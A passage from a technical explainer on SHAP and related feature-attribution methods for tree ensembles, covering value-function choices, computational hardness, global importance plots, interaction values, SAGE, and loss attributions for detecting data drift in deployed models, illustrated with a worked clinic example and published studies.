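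*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead bases its values on how the features affect one another in the real world. In its two-feature linear examples, the causal values equal the interventional ones if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if each feature affects the other. For example, if fever and cough are both symptoms of an infection and neither causes the other, this approach supports the interventional values. But the analyst has to know the causal structure, which the 2022 review notes is unknown in the vast majority of applications. The review recommends interventional values for understanding what a model computes and conditional values for understanding what information its predictions depend on. It adds that correlated features cause similar trouble in ordinary linear regression, where very different coefficients can predict equally well.

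### What exact conditional values cost

Someone who prefers conditional Shapley values cannot expect a fast exact algorithm. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) studied how the difficulty of computing these values depends on the distribution of the data.

If the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, which is easy for a decision tree. Like the integral form of TreeSHAP, the proof treats each feature as known with some probability and computes the average output. It then repeats this with different probabilities. With *n* features to vary, *n* + 1 such averages give linear equations that can be solved for the total of *v(S)* over all sets of each size. The Shapley formula needs only those totals.

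This shortcut doesn't work when features are correlated. The problem becomes intractable even for trivial classifiers when the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent once a single common cause is known. An example is a mix of flu patients and healthy patients in which symptoms are independent within each group.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove that the problem is #P-hard when the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. They conclude that path-dependent TreeSHAP can't be modified to compute exact conditional values for decision trees in polynomial time. Any single *v(S)* is easy to compute by averaging the matching rows, so the difficulty comes from the number of sets.

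*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) also finds that conditional values are NP-hard to compute, while interventional values take polynomial time. The interventional result covers ensembles that add up their trees' scores, as gradient boosting does, but explaining the class chosen by a majority vote of the trees is intractable.

Even an exact calculation from a dataset would often be useless, because few rows match. Averaging the matching rows works in the clinic example because only four combinations of symptoms exist. The 2022 review gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which very few other people probably share. If no two rows share any value, a single feature identifies the patient, so *v(S)* equals the patient's score for every non-empty set. Each feature then gets an equal share of the difference from the average, however the model uses the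 features.

Practical methods therefore approximate the conditional expectation. Some average over rows with similar values, which requires a definition of similarity, and others assume the features follow a normal distribution. The review describes two approaches as more promising: training a generative model to fill in the unknown features, or training a second model to imitate the first one's predictions when some inputs are missing. These approximations are difficult to check because the true conditional expectations are unknown outside simple simulated cases.

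For trees, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proposes two estimators that use the tree's structure. Zhou and colleagues correct the branch weights directly, training small models at every split to predict which branch a row will take from the known features. In the clinic example, such a model would give a patient with a cough an 80% chance of taking the fever branch, where the recursion uses 50%. To limit the work, Zhou and colleagues consider only the few features most closely related to each split. Three such features still require eight models per split, so they apply the method to a single shallow tree that imitates the original model. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth ten can have about a million splits, and would need about eight million models.

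## From single predictions to a summary of the model

Explaining every row of a dataset produces a table of attributions with one row per patient and one column per feature. That table is as large as the data, so people condense it into a ranking, a plot or a set of groups. Every summary depends on the choice of value function. Unless stated otherwise, the clinic figures below use the interventional value function, with the 100 training patients as reference data.

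### Global importance

The clinic's patients fall into four groups:

| Symptoms | Patients | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Fever only | 10 | 4 | −36 |
| Cough only | 10 | −36 | 4 |
| Neither | 40 | −16 | −16 |

The plain average of fever's column is (40 × 24 + 10 × 4 − 10 × 36 − 40 × 16)/100 = 0, although fever clearly matters. Each patient's attributions add up to the score minus the average score, and these differences sum to zero over the patients used to compute that average. The total over all features and patients is therefore always zero, and because the two symptoms are symmetric, each one's total is zero too.

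This is why global importance averages absolute values. For feature *i* and *n* rows,

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i^{(r)}\bigr|$$

Fever's importance is (960 + 40 + 360 + 640)/100 = 20, and so is cough's. Knowing whether a patient has a fever moves the score by 20 points on average, up or down.

A feature's importance depends on the rows as well as the model, so people who monitor models watch it over time. Averaged over the flu-season patients, with the same reference data, each symptom's importance is 21.6. Averaging over patients doesn't remove the path-dependent method's dependence on the order of the splits. On the original patients, that method gives fever an importance of 26 and cough 16.4, and the two numbers swap if the tree splits on cough first.

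Taking absolute values discards the direction of an effect, and a feature can be important without having a stable positive or negative effect. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) therefore uses the ranking only to choose which features to examine.

The average also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose a rare allergy, unrelated to the symptoms, adds 60 points to the score of one patient in 100. That patient's attribution is 59.4 and everyone else's is −0.6, so the allergy's global importance is about 1.2. A feature that raises or lowers every patient's score by 1.2 points has about the same importance.

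### The beeswarm summary plot

A summary plot keeps the individual values. Each feature has its own line, with the most important at the top. Each line has one dot per patient, placed horizontally by the feature's attribution for that patient. Dots that would overlap pile up, so the plot is also called a beeswarm. A dot's colour shows whether the patient's value for that feature is low or high. In the allergy example, the plot would show one dot far to the right and a dense pile just left of zero.

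Lundberg and colleagues drew this plot for their mortality model, trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. By 1992, 4,785 of those people had died. The model's output is a log-hazard, the logarithm of a person's death rate relative to a baseline. Age had the largest global importance, followed by sex. Being male rather than female added about 0.6 to the predicted log-hazard, which multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.8, the same increase as seven extra years of age.

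Some features, such as blood protein, matter a great deal for only a few people. Blood protein had a short bar in the usual ranking, but people with high levels formed a long tail to the right in the summary plot. The tails of other medical measurements also extended towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal measurement can signal an early death in many ways, while few measurements signal an exceptionally long life.

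### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis, with a dot for each patient. For fever in the clinic, the dots form two columns. Patients with a fever have attributions of 24 or 4, and patients without one have attributions of −16 or −36. In both columns, the higher dots are for patients who have both cough and fever or neither.

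A partial dependence plot shows only the average prediction at each feature value, here 40 with a fever and 0 without. The SHAP dependence plot also shows how much SHAP values vary among patients with the same feature value. This variation comes from interactions with other features, and colouring the dots by another feature can suggest which one is involved.

In the mortality model, the risk from systolic blood pressure began to rise between 120 and 140 mmHg, in line with earlier medical research. Among the many people with a reading of 180 mmHg, the attribution for blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Colouring the dots by age showed that age explained most of this range, since the same reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people. In their earlier paper, Lundberg and colleagues suggested that high blood pressure is less surprising in old age, and that its complications may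 take time to become fatal.

The data for the kidney model cover 10,745 visits by 3,939 people. In the model, the risk from blood pressure began to rise at about 125 mmHg. The risk from a given blood pressure varied between visits, partly with the level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove.

### Interaction values

Colour only suggests which feature causes the spread. The interaction values that TreeSHAP computes for pairs of features measure it. For two different features *i* and *j*, the formula is

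$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S} \binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets *S* that contain neither feature, and the bracket is the joint effect of *i* and *j* once the features in *S* are known. Each feature gets half, so Φ*ᵢⱼ* = Φ*ⱼᵢ*. The main effect is the rest of the attribution:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

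For the clinic patient with both symptoms, *v* is 32 with nothing known, 40 with either symptom known and 80 with both known. The bracket is 80 − 40 − 40 + 32 = 32, and the only set to sum over is the empty one, with a weight of ½. The values form a square table whose cells add up to 48:

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 8 | 16 |
| Cough | 16 | 8 |

Two thirds of the 48 points therefore come from the combination of symptoms. With path-dependent values, the joint effect was 8 points, so the choice of value function affects interactions more than it affects attributions.

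The same calculation for the other patients explains fever's dependence plot:

| Symptoms | Fever's SHAP value | Main effect | Interaction with cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Fever only | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Cough only | −36 | −32 | −4 |
| Neither | −16 | −32 | 16 |

The main effect of fever is 8 for everyone with a fever and −32 for everyone without one, so the whole 20-point gap within each column of the plot comes from the interaction with cough. One missing symptom is enough to bring the expected score from 32 down to 0, so for patients with neither symptom, the two main effects together would bring it to −32. For these patients the interaction is positive and adds the 32 points back.

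Lundberg and colleagues split the blood-pressure plot in the same way, and very little of the spread remained once they removed the interaction with age. The gap in predicted risk between men and women also varied with age and was widest at 60, which they think may reflect men's higher rate of heart disease deaths around that age. This pattern isn't visible in the ordinary summary plot because the model predicts a higher risk for men than for women at every age. In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high, which they take as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function.

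These findings describe what the models learned from observational data, so they suggest hypotheses about disease but do not test them. The interaction values come from the path-dependent algorithm. When features are correlated, as age and blood pressure are, how this algorithm divides attribution between them depends partly on the order in which the trees split.

### Grouping rows by their attributions

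Patients can have the same score for different reasons. Sixty clinic patients score 0, but their attributions for fever and cough form three groups: (4, −36), (−36, 4) and (−16, −16). Clustering rows by their attributions instead of their raw data finds such groups. Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering.

Clustering people by their attributions avoids a problem with ordinary clustering, which requires a choice of how many years of age count as much as one unit of cholesterol. Attributions all have the units of the model's output, so they can be compared directly, and features that the model barely uses hardly affect the grouping. In the mortality data, the clusters included people who had developed high blood pressure early, young people with signs of inflammation, and underweight older people, all known high-risk groups.

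Lundberg and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the attributions from the kidney patients' visits. The two main directions matched blood creatinine and protein in the urine, which doctors already use to detect reduced kidney function and kidney damage. Many of the model's other leading features also aligned with these directions. The same analysis of the raw data showed no such structure.

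Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, tested clustering on simulated data. They randomly drew 1,500 rows with ten features and assigned each row to one of three classes, mostly by the signs of its first two features: one class if both were positive, another if both were negative, and the third if the signs differed. They then trained an XGBoost model, which classified 90% of test rows correctly. Its attributions formed four clusters, although a map of the raw data showed none. Two of the four clusters belonged to the mixed-sign class, one for each way the signs could differ. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found the same two subgroups in the attributions of three classifiers, most clearly separated with a neural network.

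In the simulation, Lin and Fukuyama drew the features uniformly, so the rows had no natural groups, and the clusters came entirely from the rule that assigned the classes. A cluster of attributions is therefore a group of rows that the model treats alike. Such a cluster alone isn't evidence that a disease has distinct types.

### Gain and permutation importance

Tree libraries offered global importance scores long before SHAP. The most common, gain, adds up how much each split on a feature reduced the training error. In the clinic example, the outcome is the patients' true risk, which we assume for now equals the model's score. Predicting 32 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,536. The fever split reduces this to 512 and the cough split reduces it to 0, so fever's gain is 1,024 and cough's is 512. If the tree split on cough first, cough's gain would be 1,024 and fever's would be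 512.

Gain has the same fault as the Saabas method, because it uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. The two fever-and-cough models from earlier illustrate this fault. Each symptom group has 25 patients, and the second model adds 10 points for a cough.

| Measure | Fever, original model | Cough, original model | Fever, with 10 points for cough | Cough, with 10 points for cough |
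|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Gain lowers cough's importance from 800 to 625 and ranks it below fever, while the other two measures raise cough's importance. Lundberg and colleagues found that counting the splits on each feature, another common score, fails in the same way as gain.

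Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling fever in the clinic changes the score of half of the 50 patients with a cough by 80 points, so the mean squared error rises by 50 × ½ × 6,400/100 = 1,600. Cough gets the same score. You can use the method without knowing the model's structure, but its scores don't add up to anything meaningful. Here they total 3,200, although the features together reduce the error by only 1,536. Shuffling also produces the same unrealistic combinations of values as interventional SHAP.

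Lundberg and colleagues tested how well each method finds relevant features by simulating data with 200 independent features, only some of which affected the outcome. They ranked the features by each method and counted how many relevant ones reached the top. Over 1,000 datasets, mean absolute SHAP values beat both gain and permutation importance, for single trees and for ensembles of ten. The simulated outcomes contained strong three-way interactions, which favour a method that averages over many sets of known features. The results may not hold for correlated features or for ensembles of thousands of trees.

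### Importance to the model and importance to accuracy

Global SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the predictions. It doesn't use the outcome, so it can't show whether those movements make the predictions better.

A model can use a feature that is pure noise. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows this with data on the passengers of the Titanic. Each passenger has a unique ID number that has no bearing on survival, but the trees split on it to memorise individual passengers. As a result, its mean absolute SHAP value was well above zero, while its permutation importance was close to zero when measured on out-of-bag rows, which a given tree did not see in training. The SHAP value correctly showed that the model used the ID, but it was not evidence that the ID helps to predict survival.

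Features with many distinct values are especially prone to this because they offer more places to split, so one of them is more likely to fit the training data by chance. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) gives an example in which a boosted model's gain ranked two irrelevant features above the only informative one. Researchers disagree about whether SHAP values share this bias. The Titanic paper finds that they depend strongly on the number of distinct values. In the simulations of *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021), the number of distinct values made no difference to SHAP. However, SHAP still gave weight to irrelevant features, even though the XGBoost model, trained on only 100 rows, was 93% accurate on new data. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found that the bias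 grows with tree depth, so it should be smaller in the shallow trees typical of boosting.

Lundberg and colleagues report a more favourable result. They simulated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, using the real features from the mortality data, and their boosted trees gave weight to only those two features. But they trained the model on exact probabilities instead of random yes-or-no outcomes, which left little noise for the trees to fit.

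Computing the attributions on rows that the model did not train on is a partial safeguard. Lin and Fukuyama train on part of the data, explain the rest, and average over repeated splits. But even on new rows, averaging absolute values counts every movement of the prediction as important. The Titanic paper removes the ID's spurious weight by multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's outcome before averaging, so that movements in the wrong direction cancel those in the right one.

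Even informative features can have an uncertain rank, because a leaf's value may come from only a few training rows. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, measure this uncertainty by adding a few hypothetical rows with unknown outcomes. If 20 of a leaf's 60 rows are positive, one extra row puts the leaf's value between 20/61 and 21/61, so each attribution also becomes a range. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, two extra rows gave blood glucose a range of 0.133 to 0.141 and body mass index a range of 0.122 to 0.135. These ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are above age, whose range ends at 0.073.

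### Dividing the error with SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to accuracy instead of the prediction. Their measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(F_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(F_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

where *Y* is the outcome, ℓ is the error measure and *F_S* is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. So *v(S)* is how much the features in *S* reduce the error compared with predicting the average for everyone.

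In the clinic example, the two symptoms together reduce the squared error by 1,536, and each gets credit for 768. This is also the average of a symptom's gain when the tree splits on it first (1,024) and second (512). SAGE averages gain over all orders, just as SHAP averages the Saabas method. SAGE can also use new data, while gain comes from the training data.

When the model is wrong, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value can stay high while its SAGE value falls. After the new treatment, patients with both symptoms have a true risk of 40, but the model still predicts 80. Its predictions haven't changed, so each symptom's mean absolute SHAP value is still 20. The model's squared error is now 0.4 × 40² = 640. Predicting 32 for everyone gives the same error, 0.4 × 8² + 0.6 × 32² = 640. The symptoms no longer reduce the error, so SAGE gives each of them 0.

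Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value is the average of a feature's loss attributions over all rows, the quantity that Lundberg and colleagues tracked in their hospital monitoring study. Covert and colleagues estimate it by sampling, because explaining every row separately takes a lot of computation.

SAGE faces the same choice of value function as SHAP. If we add the "feels hot" column that duplicates fever and use conditional expectations, fever and "feels hot" get 427 each and cough gets 683, even though the trees never use the new column. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats giving credit to unused features as a defect. Covert and colleagues consider it desirable in some cases. Their sampling algorithm ignores correlation when it replaces unknown features, and in the clinic example it gives "feels hot" 0 and fever and cough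 768 each.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether importance should add up across features, since there is no natural way to divide it among features that interact. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. A SAGE value has the same units as the error measure, but it is an average over many sets of known features and doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the feature.

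### Discarding features with low importance

Practitioners often drop the features at the bottom of a SHAP ranking. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can be a serious mistake with interventional values. They construct a model on data that lie on a ring, where one feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every row in the data although the prediction clearly depends on that feature.

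A smaller example works the same way. Suppose a hospital has wards A and B at its north site and wards C and D at its south site, with equally many patients in each. Its model predicts the following scores:

| Ward | North site | South site |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 (impossible) |
| B | 40 | 80 (impossible) |
| C | 20 (impossible) | 60 |
| D | 80 (impossible) | 40 |

The ward completely determines a real patient's score, while the site alone gives no information about it, because the average score is 50 at each site. For a patient in ward A, *v*(ward) is the average of 60 and 20, which is 40, and *v*(site) is 50. The ward's attribution is ½(40 − 50) + ½(60 − 50) = 0, and the site's is 10. The ward's attribution is also 0 for every other real patient, so its global importance is 0. Dropping the ward and keeping the site would remove all of the model's ability to tell patients apart.

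The scores for impossible patients, which only hybrids receive, cause this result. They had to be chosen deliberately to cancel so exactly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to build their ring. The example shows that a zero in the summary doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature, but not how often trained models produce a misleading zero.

The guarantee holds if the SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately, including the impossible ones. A short argument shows why for two features. If the ward's value is zero everywhere, the Shapley formula rearranges to

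$$F(\text{ward}, \text{site}) = v(\varnothing) + v(\text{site}) - v(\text{ward})$$

Averaging both sides over the sites turns the left side into *v*(ward), so *v*(ward) equals a constant minus itself and must be the same for every ward. The score then depends only on the site. This averaging is valid only if the equation also holds for impossible patients, so zeros for the real patients alone are not enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the result for any number of features.

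In practice, the method shuffles each column of the data independently, then uses the shuffled rows both as reference data and as the rows to explain. In the hospital example, half of the shuffled rows describe impossible patients, and the ward's attribution for these is 20 or −20. The ward's global importance rises from 0 to 10, a correct sign that the ward should not be dropped.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a bound for importances that are small but not zero. If a model with *d* features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's importance on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than *d*²ε. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. With the mortality data's 79 features, guaranteeing a mean squared error below 0.01 would require an importance below about 0.0000016. The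 error is also averaged over the shuffled rows, so it could be larger for real patients if real rows are a small fraction of these.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for removing features. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley properties don't produce a good subset of features, and they conclude that the value function has to match the purpose of the selection. Retraining the model without the feature and comparing the errors on new data is a more direct test, but its result holds only for one removal at a time. With both fever and "feels hot" in the table, dropping either one leaves the clinic's squared error at 0, but dropping both raises it to 512.

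## Monitoring with known outcomes by dividing the error among features

Once the true outcome is known, we can divide the prediction's error, rather than the prediction itself, among the features. These shares are called loss attributions, because a loss is a measure of error.

### Loss attributions for one patient

The Shapley formula stays the same and only the value function changes. For a row *x* with the known outcome *y*, the interventional version is the average error of the hybrids:

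$$v(S) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \ell\bigl(F(x_S, z^{(r)}_{N \setminus S}),\, y\bigr)$$

The outcome *y* stays fixed whichever features are known. With no features known, *v* is the average error from giving this patient the reference patients' scores. With all features known, *v* is the model's actual error for this patient. The attributions add up to the actual error minus the average error, so a feature with a negative attribution reduced the error and one with a positive attribution increased it.

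In this example, a clinic patient has both symptoms and a true outcome of 80. The error measure is squared error, and the reference data are the 100 training patients. Forty of them have a score of 80, which gives an error of 0 against this outcome, and sixty have a score of 0, which gives an error of 6,400. The average error is 3,840. The table compares a correct record with one in which a nurse wrongly entered "no fever".

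| Known features | Correct record | Fever wrongly entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Fever | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Cough | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Both | 0 | 6,400 |
| **Fever's loss attribution** | −1,920 | +2,880 |
| **Cough's loss attribution** | −1,920 | −320 |

For the correct record, each symptom gets ½(3,200 − 3,840) + ½(0 − 3,200) = −1,920. For the wrong record, fever gets ½(6,400 − 3,840) + ½(6,400 − 3,200) = 2,880, and cough gets ½(3,200 − 3,840) + ½(6,400 − 6,400) = −320. The cough entry is correct and points towards a high risk, but it doesn't change the error once the record rules out a fever.

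The ordinary SHAP values for the wrong record are −36 for fever and 4 for cough, the same as for any patient who really has only a cough, so they don't indicate a fault.

Loss attributions are less specific when the outcome changes. After the new treatment, the true outcome for patients with both symptoms is 40. The model's score of 80 then has a squared error of 1,600, as would a score of 0, so *v* is 1,600 for every set of features and both attributions are 0. The change from −1,920 to 0 shows that the symptoms no longer help to predict these patients' outcomes. It doesn't reveal that the treatment is the cause, because the model has no column for it. Loss attributions identify the columns through which error enters a prediction, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

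SAGE values average similar attributions, but with the sign reversed and a different starting point. SAGE starts from the error of the average prediction (*XAI2CSI*, 2026), while loss attributions start from the average of the errors. For the patient above, with no features known, SAGE starts from (80 − 32)² = 2,304 instead of 3,840.

After the treatment, the model is no better than a constant prediction, and SAGE assigns each symptom 0. The average loss attribution over all patients is still −768 for each symptom, half its earlier value of −1,536, because the model still does better than giving each patient a random reference patient's score. Negative loss attributions are therefore not evidence that a model beats a constant prediction.

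### Why the tree algorithm only approximates loss attributions

Explaining each tree separately works for the margin but not for the error, because squaring *y* − *f*₁ − *f*₂ produces a term that involves both trees. Lundberg and colleagues therefore rescale the margin attributions, as they do for probabilities. For each reference row, they multiply each feature's share of the margin by the ratio of the difference in error to the difference in margin, then average the results over the reference rows. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes this kind of rescaling as an exact calculation for the last, nonlinear step, whose result then passes back to the features linearly. The rescaling in effect assumes that every point of margin changes the error by the same amount, whichever feature contributed it.

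The clinic model that adds 10 points for a cough shows the effect of this assumption. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 90 and a true outcome of 90, and the reference patient has neither symptom and scores 0. Cough's share of the margin is 50 and fever's is 40. The error falls by 8,100 as the score rises by 90, so the ratio is −90 and the loss attributions are −4,500 for cough and −3,600 for fever. The exact values are −4,900 and −3,200. A cough alone takes the score from 0 to 10, and each of those ten points reduces the error by 170 on average. The method counts a reduction of only 90 for each point, so it gives cough too little credit.

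The clinic's original model has only two possible scores, so the ratio is exact whenever the two rows have different scores. When the scores are equal, the rule divides zero by zero. For the patient whose fever is missing from the record, this happens with 60 of the 100 reference patients:

| Reference patients | Number | Margin shares (fever, cough) | Exact loss shares (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|---|
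| Fever and cough | 40 | −80, 0 | 6,400, 0 |
| Fever only | 10 | −40, 40 | 3,200, −3,200 |
| Cough only | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The missing ratio is harmless in the last two rows, where both margin shares are zero. It matters for the ten patients with only a fever. They and the explained patient both score 0, but a hybrid with their fever and the explained patient's cough scores 80. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, set the ratio to 0 in such cases. These ten references then contribute nothing, and the result is 2,560 for fever and 0 for cough instead of the correct 2,880 and −320. Another option is to use the slope of the error at the shared score, which the ratio approaches as the two scores get closer. That gives 3,200 and −640, which is wrong by the same amount in the other direction.

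The documentation for SHAP's tree explainer does not state which rule the library applies. Checking that the attributions add up can't identify the rule, because when two rows have equal scores, the features' shares cancel out whatever the ratio is. For example, in SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, the attributions for ten people in a census dataset reproduce each person's error to within a millionth, which is consistent with any of the rules. Users can test their version by explaining a row against a single reference row that has the same score for different reasons. If the attributions are all zero, the library assigns no credit in such cases. Two different rows seldom have exactly the same score in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, so this choice should matter less than the assumption of a constant ratio.

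To explain the loss, the library also needs the true labels. The baseline depends on the label, so a user has to look it up separately for positive and negative cases. The library's automatic check that attributions add up covers only the margin, and its interaction values don't yet support losses. The documentation says the "log_loss" option explains the logarithm of the loss, but the census example shows that it explains the log loss itself, which is −log *p* when the model gave the true class a probability of *p*.

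*Feature-Specific Coefficients of Determination in Tree Ensembles* (2024) presents Q-SHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for quadratic losses, such as squared error, in polynomial time. Q-SHAP's purpose is to divide a model's *R*², the proportion of the outcome's variance that the model explains, among the features.

### The hospital study

Lundberg and colleagues tested loss attributions for monitoring on records of 147,000 procedures performed at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016. The model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room from 2,185 features, including diagnosis codes, procedure types, locations and words from free-text notes. They trained an XGBoost model of 530 trees, each up to ten splits deep, on the first year of data, then ran it on the remaining three years as if it were deployed.

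The usual monitoring plot shows the model's squared error over time, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. This error rose when the training year ended, as expected, and later had short spikes that were hard to tell apart from noise. A SHAP monitoring plot instead shows the loss attributions of a single feature over time.

**Swapped rooms.** Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a coding mistake in a data pipeline. The swap didn't visibly change the total error, but the loss attributions for room 6 changed clearly from negative to positive. The swap had a large effect on the affected procedures, but they were a small fraction of the total. If a fault doubles the error on 2% of procedures, the total error rises by only 2%. Monitoring how often each room appears could also miss such a swap if the two rooms are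 equally busy.

**Missing anaesthesia records.** The loss attributions for general anaesthesia spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. The cause was the temporary configuration fault mentioned earlier, which broke the link that normally filled in the anaesthesia type when staff completed a note about putting the patient to sleep. This left the field blank for some procedures at one hospital. Nobody had noticed the fault when cleaning the data.

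One feature marks patients who are having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue. The feature reduced the error during training and for some time afterwards, but it gradually became less useful and by the end was increasing the error. The hospital had begun to use a catheter that freezes the tissue instead of burning it, which is faster. Newer burning catheters could also sense how firmly they touched the heart wall, and specialised technicians had shortened the preparation. Separate records from the department confirmed that the procedures had become much shorter during 2014.

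The researchers tested this last trend by comparing the loss attributions of ablations in the first 30,000 procedures after training with those in the last 60,000. A *t*-test gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by 2,185 to allow for testing every feature still gives about 10⁻¹⁵, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the p-value applies to one feature that the researchers had already picked out, and it doesn't measure how well the plots would work as an alarm.

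The study has other limits as a test of monitoring. It was retrospective, so the researchers could look at three years of data at once, while a monitoring team has to decide each week whether a small rise deserves attention. They planted only one fault and knew which feature to look at. They set no threshold for an alarm and reported neither a false-alarm rate nor how many of the 2,185 possible plots they inspected. They also chose the model's settings on a random split of all four years, so the simulated deployment was not fully separate from development. The two unplanned discoveries are stronger evidence than the room swap, because the researchers didn't know about those problems beforehand. But a simple count of blank entries would probably have found the anaesthesia fault.

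The same attributions can show how a feature helps. Time of day reduced the error most just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when this hospital system schedules long planned operations.

### Later tests

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested loss attributions on a boosted-tree model of mortality, trained on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and applied to surveys from 2009 to 2014. They simulated a fault by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms from 2011 onwards. The plot of ordinary SHAP values for weight kept roughly the same shape, so the fault would have been hard to see without colouring the points by survey period. The fault was clear in the loss attributions for people who died, because the inflated weights led the model to underestimate their risk.

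The fault was not clearly visible among people who survived, because the model treats a higher weight as protective and the wrong weights made its correct predictions of survival more confident. Such a fault therefore shows up only in the patients it harms, whose outcomes may be rare or slow to arrive.

The test also found a natural change, in which loss attributions for blood lead were much higher in the later surveys than in the training data, although the ordinary SHAP values looked similar. To check whether features with positive loss attributions make predictions worse, Chen and colleagues hid them from the model, and the average error fell. Hiding features according to their ordinary SHAP values did not reduce the error. Chen and colleagues' method was about 100 times as fast as methods that work for any model. They caution that it does not guarantee all the usual Shapley properties,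 and recommend it for debugging rather than for high-stakes decisions.

Loss attributions can also move in the wrong direction when a feature becomes more important in the real world than it was in training. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) describes a simulation in which an XGBoost model trains on 50 features. Over ten later periods, the effect of one feature on the outcome fades to zero while the effect of another grows. A simpler version with a linear model can be solved by hand. Suppose the outcome is a sum of independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model has correctly learned a weight of 1 for each. If a feature's true effect then changes to β, its wrong weight adds (β − 1)² to the mean squared error. Its average loss attribution is −2β, and its SAGE value is 2β − 1. As β rises above 1, the error grows, but both measures make the feature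 look more helpful to the model.

| True effect of the feature | Added error | Average loss attribution | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Fades to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Grows to 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 |

Both changes add the same amount of error. The fading feature gets less credit for reducing error, as the heart procedure did in the hospital study, but the growing feature seems to help more than before. Its true effect is now larger, so its weight removes more error than it used to, even though that weight is now too small. A team that monitors only for rising loss attributions would miss this change, so it also needs to watch the total error.

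More recently, *Explainable Federated Learning* (Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, 2026) tested SAGE as a drift alarm for models that several organisations train together in rounds without pooling their data. The system looks for changes over time in the errors and SAGE values that each organisation reports. Across six synthetic and real datasets, it detected drift with an average F1 score of 0.97 and an average delay of 1.9 rounds. Both missed drifts and false alarms lower the F1 score, so it measures something that the hospital study did not. The system matched or outperformed standard drift detectors, and it also identifies the features involved. The detection rate may not carry over to a fixed tree ensemble in production, because the models in this study were still being trained.

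Some systems use ordinary SHAP values to explain a rise in error. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for supply-chain forecasts, first detects drift by other means. It then subtracts each feature's average SHAP value in a baseline period from its average in the drift period, and treats large increases as the causes of the extra error. These differences explain why the average prediction changed, which may not be why the error changed. In the clinic example, the flu season raises the average SHAP value of each symptom from 0 to 8, although the model is as accurate as before. The new treatment raises the mean squared error from 0 to 640 without changing any SHAP value.

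### Dividing a fall in performance among changes in the data

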